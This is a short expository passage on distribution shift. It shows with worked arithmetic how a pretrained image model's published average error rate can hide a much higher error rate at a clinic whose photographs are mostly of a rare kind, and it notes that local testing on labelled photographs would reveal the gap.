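Which reading matters more depends on who is using the model. Suppose a large pretrained model misclassifies 2% of familiar photographs and 60% of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the photographs people send it, its overall error rate is 2.6%, and most users will never notice a problem. At a clinic where the rare kind makes up 45% of the photographs, the error rate is 28.1%, the same as the original dog program's. The clinic would not see this problem in the published average, but would find it by testing the model on a hundred labelled photographs of its own.
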